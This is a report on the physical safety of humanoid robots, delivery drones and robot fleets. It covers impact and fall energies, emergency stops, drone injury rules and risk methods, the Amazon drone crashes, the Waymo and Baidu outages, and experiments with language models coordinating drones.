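The best-known public claim that a humanoid exceeded an injury threshold comes from a lawsuit against Figure, the maker of the Helix robots. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, filed the suit in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025 (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*). He alleges that impact tests on the company's F.02 model produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult skull (Robotics and Automation News, 2025).

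The suit also describes a malfunctioning robot that punched a refrigerator and, according to Futurism, narrowly missed an employee. Futurism reports that the gash in the steel door was a quarter of an inch deep, while Robotics and Automation News reports three-quarters. Gruendel says Figure dismissed him after he warned its chief executive, Brett Adcock. According to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations are falsehoods it will discredit in court.

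These allegations come from a dismissed employee, though one whose job was to know the test results. A multiple of the skull's breaking force is also hard to interpret without details of the test. By the formula above, an arm that behaves like a 5 kg mass and moves at 5 m/s would hit a fixed instrument with about 4,300 N. The same blow to a 4.4 kg head that is free to move would produce about 3,000 N. The formula is only rough at such forces, but the difference shows how much the test method can affect the result. Without waiting for the court, a hospital can ask any supplier for impact results, together with the speed, the instrument and the limits in force during the test.

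### What a fall releases

A fall involves far more energy than a bump. The ward robot's centre of mass is about 0.9 m above the floor, so a fall releases 70 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.9 m, or about 620 J. The same robot walking at 1 m/s has 35 J of kinetic energy.

If a humanoid robot 1.7 m tall topples like a rigid rod hinged at the feet, its head hits the floor at √(3gL), where L is its height, or about 7 m/s (25 km/h). An object dropped from the same height would land at only 5.8 m/s. The head lands faster because the lower parts of a toppling rod transfer some of their energy to the top. From a lean of 5 degrees, the whole fall takes about 1.2 seconds.

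If the robot fell onto a patient lying in bed 0.8 m above the floor, its head would hit her at about 5 m/s, before the fall was complete. By then the fall would have released about 330 J. With a third of the robot's mass acting at the head, the chest formula gives a force of about 3,000 N, more than ten times the limit for a bump. The formula is unreliable so far above the pain threshold, but the excess is too large to dismiss.

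ISO's *Safety of machinery*, a draft on contact with machines in general, limits the mildest class of impact to 0.18 J per square centimetre. A robot landing on someone with 620 J would meet that limit only if the energy were spread evenly over about a third of a square metre of the person's body.

These greatly simplified estimates treat the robot as a rod with evenly spread mass, which puts its centre of mass at 0.85 m rather than 0.9 m. They also assume that its feet don't slip, its joints stay locked, and it starts almost at rest. A real robot whose knees folded would probably land more slowly, while one that tripped in mid-stride would start its fall with extra speed. The floor and the robot's frame would also absorb part of the energy. A supplier can replace these estimates with measurements by dropping its robot onto an instrumented dummy.

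The IEEE Humanoid Study Group, whose more than 60 members examined gaps in the standards, identified stability as the main safety problem, according to MIT Technology Review. The group's leader, Prather (2025), writes in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that no current standard fully addresses the risks of dynamic balance, although ISO is drafting one, ISO 25785-1. In its final report, the group calls for measures of stability and for work on how robots respond to a fall, according to Oitzman (2025) in *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*.

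### What happens when somebody presses stop

When something goes wrong with a factory arm, cutting the power is usually the safest response, because brakes hold the arm and its base is bolted to the floor. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that cutting power to a walking humanoid can cause a fall more dangerous than the original hazard. But leaving the power on lets a faulty controller keep moving the limbs, as may have happened when the robot at the Beijing conference thrashed on the floor.

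IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. The last two columns apply them to a standing or walking humanoid.

| Stop | Power to the motors | If the balance controller works | If the balance controller is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | Off immediately | The robot falls | The robot falls, but stops driving its limbs |
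| Category 1 | On until the machine has stopped, then off | The robot can sit or kneel first | It may fall or thrash until the power goes off |
| Category 2 | Stays on after the stop | The robot stands still and can resume work | It may keep moving indefinitely |

Under ISO's standard for emergency stops, a stop that a person triggers by pressing the emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Category 2 can suit a protective stop, which the safety system triggers by itself, for example when a nurse steps in front of the robot. The robot still moves slightly during a category 2 stop, because it has to keep adjusting its ankles and hips to stay upright. A monitor that checks for standstill must therefore tolerate small movements, and the supplier should be able to explain how small.

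A Category 1 emergency stop relies on the balance controller to sit the robot down safely, and that controller may be the part that has failed.

The history of Digit, a warehouse humanoid, shows how hard it is to stop such a robot safely. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* says that the third generation had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added an external safety controller, but the robot would fall if communication with it failed. Later, Agility put a separate safety computer inside the robot, which could intervene if the main software made a mistake, and added a category 1 stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that this type of stop keeps the power on until Digit has stopped without falling over.

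The safety computer meets performance level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. That level means less than one dangerous failure per million hours, a good rate for the electronics that trigger the stop, but it doesn't cover the robot's ability to stay upright while stopping. Agility still judged these measures insufficient to protect people nearby and kept every deployed robot behind barriers.

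A sensible compromise is to give the balance controller a fixed time to bring the robot down, then have a separate circuit cut the power whether or not the robot is down. With a two-second limit, a faulty robot could thrash for at most two seconds after the stop is triggered. A successful stop from a standing position proves very little, so the assessor should ask for tests when the robot is on one leg, turning with a load, or has a dead motor in one knee.

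DGUV's guide also requires a way for people trapped by a stopped robot to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the brakes. But if a standing humanoid has trapped a patient's arm against a bed rail, releasing all its brakes could make it fall on her. The supplier needs a procedure for freeing her that one nurse can carry out alone.

### Robots that kneel, fall carefully or have wheels

Agility unveiled its newest robot, Digit 5, in September 2026 and says that it responds to people by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). In Agility's promotional video, the robot drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner. A separate safety controller triggers these responses, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı*,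 in the Turkish daily Türkiye Gazetesi, adds that the robot can switch off its motors as it sits, which would make the manoeuvre a category 1 stop.

If kneeling lowered the ward robot's centre of mass to 0.5 m, a later fall would release about 340 J instead of 620 J. But the robot has to detect the person and finish kneeling while it is still balanced, so kneeling doesn't help if it trips. According to techAU, Digit 5 weighs 129 kg and is 1.81 m tall. If its proportions match the ward robot's, a fall from standing would release about 1,200 J.

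So far, the public evidence for Digit 5 consists mainly of a video and the company's statements. Early access is due in the first half of 2027. Agility Robotics uses "cooperative safety" to mean sharing a space with people at a safe distance, so the robot is supposed to avoid contact altogether. Agility expects its robots to work in the back rooms of hospitals, among trained staff, before they work in places where they meet the public, which it says will need far more advanced technology and stronger evidence. A ward full of patients and visitors is one of those public places. A robot that knelt whenever someone appeared could also block a doorway while staff were pushing a bed through.

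When a humanoid robot can no longer recover its balance, software can control the fall by folding the knees, lowering the hips and turning the body before it lands. Designers often aim to protect the robot, as with the airbags for humanoids that IEEE Spectrum describes, but this can conflict with the safety of people. For example, a robot that falls onto a mattress to limit damage to itself could injure a patient lying there. The assessor should find out whether the software takes account of people when it chooses the direction of a fall, and what it does if every direction is occupied.

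The energy released in a fall is proportional to the robot's mass, so a 30 kg robot with the same shape would release about 265 J. Its head would still land at 7 m/s, because the speed depends only on height, so a light robot should preferably be short as well. Compliant joints, which give way when pushed, reduce the force of a blow from an arm by separating part of the motor's inertia from the limb. They do little in a fall, because the weight of the whole body comes down.

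A robot with a wide wheeled base stays upright without power, so a nurse can use a category 0 stop without bringing it down on anyone. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) likewise describes legged humanoids as a bigger risk near people than comparable machines on wheels. The base has to be stable without power, because a robot that balances on two wheels will fall over just as a two-legged one does. A tall robot can also tip if it reaches too far with a heavy load or hits a door sill at speed.

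Legs are useful on stairs and rough ground. Hospital floors already have to suit wheeled beds, drip stands and meal trolleys, so a robot that only fetches supplies has little need for legs. A supplier that offers a two-legged robot for this job should have to explain what benefit of the legs justifies the risk of a 620 J fall.

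## Drones flying near and above people

A 5 kg delivery drone flying at 15 m/s has about 560 J of kinetic energy, nearly as much as the 70 kg ward robot releases when it falls over. Cutting the power increases the danger, because the drone then drops onto whatever is below. An assessor has to work out the risk to people on the ground and, separately, the risk of a collision with another aircraft.

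### How likely a drone is to hit someone

Ground risk is the product of four numbers: how often the drone comes down out of control, how many people are in the open below it, how large an area it strikes, and how likely the impact is to cause a serious injury.

This example for the delivery street uses invented numbers. The drone loses control once in 10,000 flight hours. The area has 3,000 residents per square kilometre, a tenth of them outdoors. A falling drone 1 m across hits anyone standing within about 0.8 m of its centre, an area of about 2 m². A crash therefore has about a 1 in 1,700 chance of hitting somebody. If half of those hits cause serious injury, the drone seriously injures someone about once in 33 million flight hours.

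At break time, the school has 400 children in a playground of 4,000 m², or one child for every 10 m², so one crash in five there would hit a child. Flying above the playground for a minute adds as much risk as flying above the rest of the street for five and a half hours.

When a language model picks a drone's drop point, its choice mainly affects how many people are below. The supplier's failure rate probably doesn't include these choices, so the assessor needs a separate figure for how often the model picks a place with people in it.

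### What the impact does to a person

American law limits how badly a drone may injure someone. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates drones under 55 pounds (25 kg) through a set of rules known as Part 107. The FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021) added four categories of flight over people:

- Category 1 covers drones of up to 0.55 pounds (250 g), including everything on board.
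- Category 2 covers heavier drones. Any injury must be less severe than one from a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds (15 J), roughly a 1 kg steel ball dropped from 1.5 m.
- Category 3 raises the limit to 25 foot-pounds (34 J) but bans flights over open-air crowds. The drone may fly over a closed site if everyone there knows about it. Elsewhere, it may pass over people but not linger above them.
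- Category 4 covers drones with an airworthiness certificate, which depends on proven reliability.

The first three categories also ban exposed blades that would cut skin. The 25 foot-pound limit was still in force in June 2026, according to *Category 3 operations* in the eCFR, the government's online text of the regulation.

The drone's 560 J is not directly comparable with these limits because it is the kinetic energy just before impact, and the person absorbs only part of it. Some of the energy bends the drone's arms and cracks its shell, and some stays with the drone as it glances off. A steel ball hardly deforms, so it transfers far more of its energy to a small area.

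The FAA gives the example of the DJI Phantom 3, a small camera drone. In one orientation, it could hit a person with 130 foot-pounds (176 J) of kinetic energy before exceeding the Category 2 limit. This result comes from ASSURE, a research group that ran more than 500 impact tests and simulations with 16 kinds of drone, using crash-test dummies and later human cadavers. ASSURE also found that a small change in the drone's orientation or point of impact can greatly change how much energy it transfers.

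If the 5 kg drone absorbed impact as well as the Phantom, a hit at 15 m/s would injure a person as much as a rigid object with about 48 J, which exceeds both limits. Under a parachute at 5 m/s, the drone has only 63 J, equivalent to about 5 J from a rigid object, which is well within both limits. But a stiff carbon-fibre frame or a battery-first landing could remove much of this advantage over a rigid object, so the supplier has to test its own drone.

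ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Assessing the Safety of Small Unmanned Aircraft Impacts* describes four methods. The simplest calculates the kinetic energy at impact and compares it with a threshold such as 54 foot-pounds (73 J). The others use an instrumented head, a full crash-test dummy, or a comparison with the energy transfer that a regulator specifies. ASTM notes that the dummy tests can assess neck injuries as well as head injuries.

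| Case | Joules | Foot-pounds |
|---|---|---|
| Category 2 limit, rigid object | 15 | 11 |
| Category 3 limit, rigid object | 34 | 25 |
| 5 kg drone under a parachute at 5 m/s, still air | 63 | 46 |
| ASTM threshold for the simplest method | 73 | 54 |
| The same parachute descent in a 5 m/s wind | 125 | 92 |
| 5 kg drone at 15 m/s | 563 | 415 |

With a parachute, the drone's impact energy stays within the 73 J threshold only in nearly still air. The drone drifts with the wind as it descends, and a sideways wind of just over 2 m/s adds enough energy to exceed the threshold. A parachute also needs height to open. If the drone's motors stop 10 m above a garden, it lands 1.4 seconds later at 14 m/s, quite possibly before the parachute has filled.

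ASSURE and the drone industry told the FAA that the limits were too strict, while the City of New York asked what they would mean for infants and elderly people. The FAA replied that the 11 foot-pound value accounts for different groups and averages the risk across them. That average provides little assurance of safety on a street where many of the people are children.

### The European method

European regulators start from the place where the drone will fly. Their usual method for flights of medium risk is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which an international group of aviation authorities called JARUS developed. The operator first finds a ground risk class from the drone's size, its speed and the number of people below. For a drone up to 1 m across that flies no faster than 25 m/s, version 2.5 gives these classes:

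| People per square kilometre | Ground risk class |
|---|---|
| 5 to 50 | 3 |
| 50 to 500 | 4 |
| 500 to 5,000 | 5 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | 6 |
| More than 50,000 | 7 |

Each step up in class represents about ten times the risk. The street is in class 5. The playground at break is in class 7 because it has the equivalent of 100,000 people per square kilometre. The operator also has to count people in a buffer beside the route. In the simplest version, the buffer's width equals the drone's height above the ground, so the operator of a drone flying at 60 m has to include a playground 50 m to one side.

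The operator can then lower the class with safety measures, such as a parachute that has been shown to reduce injuries. The operator can also lower it if people are indoors, but this doesn't apply to a playground. The final class and a separate rating for air risk determine which of six assurance levels applies, and that level sets how much evidence the operator must provide. With low air risk, class 5 leads to level IV, which corresponds to losing control no more than once in 10,000 flight hours. Class 7 leads to level VI, which corresponds to no more than once in a million hours.

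SORA factors in the chance of an accident, whereas the injury limits in Part 107's Categories 2 and 3 apply however rarely the drone fails. But SORA's result is only as accurate as the population figure used. A map of where people live shows almost nobody at a school, so the operator should count the pupils present when the drone will fly.

### Avoiding other aircraft

Helicopters, small planes, gliders and crop dusters often fly below 500 feet (150 m), in the same airspace as delivery drones. An air ambulance or a police helicopter might fly over the street. In beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) flight, nobody on the operating side can see the drone directly, so they can't watch the airspace around it for traffic. The operator therefore needs detect-and-avoid, the equipment and procedures for noticing other aircraft and steering clear of them.

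GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes the main options for making drones and crewed aircraft visible to each other. Many crewed aircraft carry ADS-B Out, a transmitter that broadcasts their satellite position, altitude and speed at least once a second. A drone operator can receive these broadcasts with ADS-B In. The FAA generally doesn't let small drones transmit ADS-B themselves, partly because so many of them could overload the frequencies. A small drone's operator can therefore detect a helicopter with ADS-B Out, but the drone won't appear on the helicopter pilot's traffic display. Drones do broadcast a signal called Remote ID, but it is meant to help police find the operator, and its range varies greatly.

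| Method | What it can detect | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| ADS-B In | Broadcasting aircraft, often miles away | Misses silent aircraft; hills block signals; GPS jamming |
| Cameras | Silent aircraft as well | Confuse birds with aircraft; clouds and darkness |
| Microphones | Silent aircraft, from engine and propeller noise | Wind and road traffic |
| Ground radar | Silent aircraft, day and night | Short range; hard to move |

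By December 2025, the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for drone flights beyond visual line of sight, most of which relied on ADS-B In. Pilots' groups told GAO that drones should carry a second kind of sensor. One drone company objected that extra equipment makes a drone heavier and a collision more dangerous. That objection is reasonable for a 5 kg drone, but the operator can put radar or cameras on the ground instead, where their weight doesn't matter.

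Once a nearby aircraft has been detected, the drone still has to avoid it. Some drones can manoeuvre away by themselves, while others depend on an operator to send a command. If the ADS-B receiver is also on the ground, a drone that loses its radio link can receive neither the warning nor the operator's command.

### When the link or a motor fails

A drone that loses its radio link follows a preprogrammed response. It might hover for a few seconds in case the link returns, then fly home or land. The operator has to choose this response for each part of the route, since a straight line home could cross a playground. If the language model runs on a remote computer, the drone also loses access to the model, so the response must not depend on the model.

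A drone with six or eight motors may stay controllable after one fails and reach a nearby landing place. If all the motors stop at 60 m, the drone hits the ground in about 3.5 seconds, and only a parachute can slow its fall.

Because there is so little time, people should choose the emergency landing places before the flight and store them in the autopilot. Software that searches a map for a large, flat, grassy area could easily select the school's playing field. A flat roof with no public access or a fenced corner of a car park would be better, even if landing there destroys the drone. On the final approach, a downward camera can check for people, but this helps only if the drone still has enough power to go elsewhere.

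### The American proposal for routine flights out of sight

In August 2025, the FAA proposed rules, called Part 108, to replace case-by-case permission for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). The drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds (600 kg) and would fly no higher than 400 feet (120 m). Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* explains that an organisation would need a permit for smaller operations or a certificate for larger and riskier ones. The organisation would also have to plan for lost links and report every loss of control and any damage above $500.

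The organisation would be responsible for safety, rather than an individual pilot. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, from a Washington think tank, describes the two required roles: an operations supervisor for the whole service and a flight coordinator who monitors individual flights. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. (How many drones one person can safely watch is a separate problem.)

The proposal divides places into five categories by population density and sets stricter conditions as density rises. Drones could fly over people, but not over large open-air gatherings such as concerts. The requirement to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position would apply only in the densest category and in the controlled airspace around busier airports (Classes B and C).

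CSIS argues that this confuses two kinds of risk. Population density helps to predict whether a falling drone will hit someone, but it does little to predict whether a drone will meet another aircraft. Crop dusters, for example, fly low over places where hardly anyone lives.

The most contentious part concerns who gives way. Under Part 107, drones must yield to every other aircraft. Under the proposal, a drone would have priority over a crewed aircraft unless one of four exceptions applied, which Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) lists:

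- The crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out or another approved device.
- It is in Class B or C airspace.
- It is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport.
- It is over an area in the densest population category.

Together, the two provisions mean that outside the busiest airspace and the densest areas, a drone wouldn't need to detect a glider that isn't broadcasting its position, yet the glider's pilot would have to yield to the drone. If the pilot first sees the drone 500 m ahead and the closing speed is 50 m/s, the pilot has 10 seconds to avoid a collision. In its guidance for pilots, the FAA estimates that it takes 12.5 seconds to see an aircraft, recognise the danger and move out of the way.

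Pilots also object that some aircraft, such as gliders and ultralights, can't easily comply because they may have no electrical system to power ADS-B Out. Some pilots fear that the authorities would use the broadcasts to track them or enforce noise rules. Other commenters warned that right-of-way rules that vary by area would confuse people. More than half of about 3,100 substantive comments dealt with right of way, according to DroneXL, a trade site. AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* reports that the FAA reopened the consultation in January 2026 to ask about right of way and about devices that make aircraft detectable.

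Supporters reply that broadcasting is the most reliable way to make aircraft visible to each other. Some drone makers consider even the limited duty to detect aircraft that don't broadcast technically unrealistic, and want more crewed aircraft to transmit instead. The FAA plans to set requirements for a cheap portable transmitter that would work without the aircraft's electrical system. In the government's tests of portable devices, however, the device's position in the cockpit, the direction it faced and the aircraft's construction could weaken the signal.

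A cheap transmitter would help but wouldn't cover every aircraft. Police and military aircraft, for instance, may be allowed to switch off their broadcasts. The pilots have the better case wherever a drone can't detect an aircraft that isn't broadcasting, because neither side can then count on seeing the other. CSIS supports the rule overall but wants independent detection wherever drones are reasonably likely to meet such aircraft. The operator on the school's street could avoid the dispute by having its drone give way to every crewed aircraft, whatever the final rule allows.

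The FAA wants all aircraft eventually to share their positions electronically, with two-way communication between drones and crewed aircraft. GAO found that the FAA had not decided who would do what or set technical milestones. GAO recommended that the FAA do both, and the Department of Transportation agreed. The first systems are not due until about 2035, so a safety case for a drone that flies now can't rely on them.

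The FAA sent its final Part 108 rule to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). It had already missed a 1 February deadline set by executive order. The review was still under way on 3 December, four days before the statutory deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Until a final rule takes effect, BVLOS operators still need a waiver or exemption.

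### Delivery drones that hit cables and a crane

On 20 November 2026, an Amazon MK30 drone delivered shampoo to a garden in Huntington Woods, near Detroit. As it climbed away, it hit a fibre-optic cable, lost a propeller and crashed onto the neighbour's garage while a woman was walking past. WSVN's *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo in Detroit-area neighborhood*, a CNN report, says nobody was injured. The FAA's preliminary report says the drone became entangled in power lines, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*.

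The FAA opened an investigation, according to *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* (Betz, 2026). *After drone crash-lands on Metro Detroit rooftop, federal regulators are gathering information* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, was gathering information but had not decided whether to open a formal investigation. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* describes both agencies as investigating.

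Amazon says that the MK30 can detect and avoid obstacles such as clotheslines that satellite images may miss. It is unclear why the drone didn't avoid this cable. The customer, Jim Brennan, told a local television station that he realised the drone was under a wire and would hit it as it rose. He had no way to stop the drone. On the school's street, whoever surveys a drop point therefore has to check both the ground and the whole path of the drone's climb for obstacles.

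Amazon confirmed that another MK30 had already caught an internet cable in Waco, Texas, in November 2025, also while climbing away from a delivery. Earlier that autumn, two MK30s hit a crane outside Phoenix. WSVN reports that both were substantially damaged and that Amazon briefly halted flights. The company concluded that nothing was wrong with the drones or their supporting technology, but it added inspections for moving obstacles such as cranes. A crane can arrive after an area has been surveyed, so a system can fail even when its parts work. If Amazon is right, the crane accident is another example of this.

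Amazon calls such incidents extremely rare and says it flies nearly 6,000 deliveries a day. At that rate, an accident that happens once in a million deliveries would occur about every five and a half months. The reports don't include a complete count of crashes, so they aren't enough to confirm or refute Amazon's claim. None of them attributes an accident to a language model. The accidents are still relevant to drones that use one, because a model given the instruction "leave it by the back door" may have no information about the wires above the door.

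### Drones stationed inside schools

Some drones are meant to fly close to children. The Texas company Campus Guardian Angel places small drones in schools for use against an armed attacker, and Florida's legislature funded a trial in 2025. After staff raise the alarm, remote pilots fly the drones through the building. The drones can distract an attacker with noise and lights, spray an irritant or ram him.

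The main safeguard is that people, rather than a language model, fly the drones and decide whom to confront. But pilots who are under pressure and watching through a small camera can still mistake a frightened pupil or a plain-clothes police officer for an attacker. The physical risk also remains, because a 1 kg drone at 20 m/s has 200 J of kinetic energy and almost no room to avoid bystanders in a crowded corridor.

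A school might reasonably accept more risk from a drone during a shooting than from a delivery drone, but it should not accept that added risk during a false alarm or a drill. Before installing the drones, it should know who can authorise a launch, whether the police can take control of the drones or call them back, and whether the system can keep them at low speed until someone confirms an attack. The supplier should also provide results from impact tests for a child's head, since ramming is one of the drones' intended functions.

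## Fleets and swarms

Delivery companies rarely fly only one drone, and a hospital may buy more robots if the first works well. A fleet is a group of machines run by one operator, while a swarm is a group whose machines coordinate directly with each other. In both, shared software can make all the machines fail at once, and machines that each work correctly can still get in each other's way. Messages can also arrive late, get lost or be misunderstood by the receiver. Tests on a single machine reveal almost nothing about these problems.

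The best public evidence on fleets comes from driverless taxis, because companies already run hundreds of them in a single city. They differ from drones and humanoid robots, which can fall when they stop, but they depend on shared software, radio links and remote staff, much as a fleet of ward robots or drones would.

### One fault in every machine

In a common-cause failure, one fault, such as a bad update, makes many machines fail together. Machines of the same type usually run the same model, use the same map and receive the same updates, and they may all depend on one cloud service.

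Suppose a hospital has 20 robots, and each stops working on one day in every 100. The faults could be independent, like worn joints, or a single fault in the cloud service could stop all 20 robots on the same day.

| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Stoppages per robot | 1 in 100 days | 1 in 100 days |
| Stoppages in the whole fleet | 73 a year | 73 a year |
| Days with at least one robot stopped | 66 a year | 3 or 4 a year |
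| Days with three or more stopped | 1 in about 3 years | 3 or 4 a year |
| Days with all 20 stopped | Practically never | 3 or 4 a year |

A one-year trial of a single robot would show three or four stoppages in both versions, so assessors couldn't use it to tell them apart. Real fleets have both independent and shared faults. If 5% of each robot's stoppages have a shared cause, all 20 of the hospital's robots stop at once about every five and a half years. A spare robot with the same software wouldn't help on that day, so the ward needs enough people to carry the supplies.

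On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis belonging to the Chinese internet company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system malfunction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car was in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local reports that some stayed inside for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries.

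凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary, attributes the outage to lost contact with the cloud, which made each car stop where it was. It also mentions several rear-end collisions. This explanation remains unconfirmed, because Baidu had not published a cause when the service partly restarted in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). If it is correct, the cars carried out their programmed safety response. Stopping may be reasonable for one car on a quiet street, but it works poorly for a hundred cars on busy roads. The hospital should ask where its robots would stop if the Wi-Fi failed, since a robot stopped in a doorway can block a bed.

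A shared fault can also stay hidden until something triggers it. In May 2026 the American robotaxi company Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles because their software might let them drive into standing water on faster roads. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that Waymo later suspended its Atlanta service after floods held up several cars, one of which needed recovery. A test in dry weather would have missed the fault in every recalled vehicle, and heavy rain tends to reach much of a city's fleet on the same day.

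### When correct machines block a street

In an interaction failure, each machine follows its rules but the group still causes trouble. Residents of northwest Atlanta complained in 2026 that empty Waymo cars kept driving in and out of their dead-end streets. One neighbour estimated that 50 came through between six and seven in the morning, according to WSB-TV's *Empty Waymos invade Atlanta neighborhood, circle cul-de-sac for hours with no passengers*. After a resident put a children-at-play sign in the road, eight cars got stuck trying to turn round.

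The figure of 50 is one resident's estimate. Good Morning America's *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac* (2026) repeats it from the local station, whose crew saw only one car, with somebody in the driver's seat. But residents had videos, and Waymo replied that it had "already addressed this routing behavior". One empty car turning round in a dead end is harmless, so a test with one car would have found nothing wrong. The same routing system sent the cars there, so the incident seems to have had a common cause.

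A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 had more serious effects. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before going. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) says requests began to overwhelm its staff at about 5 p.m. and some cars waited at junctions for an answer. It suspended the service 55 minutes later.

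Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Waymo says not all of these stops were at dark traffic lights, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car. It reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. It also says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably confused the number of stops with the number of cars.

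Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller outages. They failed when hundreds of cars needed answers on one evening. The company has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask less often.

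The law scholar Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. Remote staff may therefore have to free certain cars first, which is difficult if their system treats every car as independent. So having more staff might not have cleared the streets.

The ward could have the same problem on a smaller scale. A sensible rule for one robot is to wait outside a patient's room until a nurse calls it in. But if six robots follow that rule while every nurse is busy with a cardiac arrest, they will queue in the corridor that the resuscitation team needs. The hospital could limit the corridor to two waiting robots and send the others back to the supply room.

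### How machines coordinate

Coordination failures begin with the information that machines exchange. If a message arrives half a second late, a drone flying at 15 m/s travels another 7.5 m before receiving it. A lost message is dangerous if the receiver proceeds unless told to stop. Machines can also misread a message that arrives on time. For example, "keep the corridor clear" could mean standing against the wall or leaving the corridor.

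There are three common ways to coordinate a group, and real systems often combine them.

| Method | How it works | What is easier to verify | What is harder to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central planning | One computer gives every machine a route and a time | The whole plan, before anything moves | The response when the computer or its links fail |
| Local rules | Each machine reacts to its neighbours, for example by staying 5 m away from them | Each rule, and the loss of any one machine | What the group does in a crowded or unusual space |
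| Language models exchanging messages | Machines divide up the work in ordinary words | The message log, which a person can read | Whether every machine understands the words alike and acts on them |

*FACA* (2025) describes how language models can let robots exchange information in ordinary language instead of through fixed protocols and adapt to new situations without extensive reprogramming. But in tests of mixed robot teams, *DynaHMRC* (2026) found that robots repeatedly sent identical messages, moved back and forth between the same few places, and picked up and put down the same object several times.

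If two ward robots meet at a narrow doorway and each waits for the other, neither moves. Computer scientists call this deadlock. *DPBench* (2026) tested language-model agents in software, not in robots, by making them compete for shared resources at the same moment. Agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked about 90% of the time. One round of messages made no difference, but three rounds almost eliminated the problem.

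A prompt that gave the agents a standard rule, such as a fixed order for taking resources, also worked. At a doorway, a rule that the robot leaving the room goes first is much easier to check than three rounds of negotiation. *DPBench* also found that deadlock almost disappeared when the group grew from five agents to ten, and that it fell even for agents that chose at random. A supplier's result for one group size may therefore not hold for a larger or smaller group.

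### Experiments with language models in charge

In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) had language models control ten simulated drones. In the hardest flying task, the drones had to form a star, land and switch off without colliding. Six models each made ten attempts from identical starting conditions, and 45 of the 60 attempts failed. GPT 5.2 did best with six successes, GLM 4.7 had five, and two smaller or faster models had none.

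The researchers made this task difficult on purpose by sending drones to distant positions, spaced only 5 m apart, so that their paths would cross. GPT 5.2 had three collisions in ten attempts. Newer models would probably do better, but the variation between runs came entirely from the language models, so a single successful demonstration is weak evidence that such a system is safe.

Many missions also failed after the main task was complete. When the drones had to spread out over an area, GPT 5.2 often got them to their positions but failed to land them all and disarm their motors. Only two of its ten attempts counted as full successes. The software checked for drones still in the air, but it responded by sending the model another prompt. Operators should not rely on a prompt to land drones that are still flying above a street.

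*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of controlling four simulated drones. Either a single model flew all four, or a commander model gave written orders to a separate model for each drone. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 50% of episodes when it flew the drones itself and 93.3% as commander. No model that flew all four succeeded in more than 53.3% of episodes.

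Speed explains much of this difference. A large model that flew the whole group needed about seven seconds to produce each set of four actions, so the group moved about eight times a minute. With a commander, the group moved 29 times a minute. Another problem was that some smaller models gave all four drones the same command, even though each drone had a different view.

Park and colleagues tested their system on real hardware, using two small DJI Tello drones. The drones had to find three numbers, add them and fly to the place marked with the total. Nine of 18 flights failed. In five of these, the drones didn't find and read all the numbers. In three, the system misread the numbers or added them wrongly, and in one it got the total right but didn't reach the marked place. The team used only two drones because more than two Tellos interfered with each other over Wi-Fi, which a simulation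 with perfect radio links would not show.

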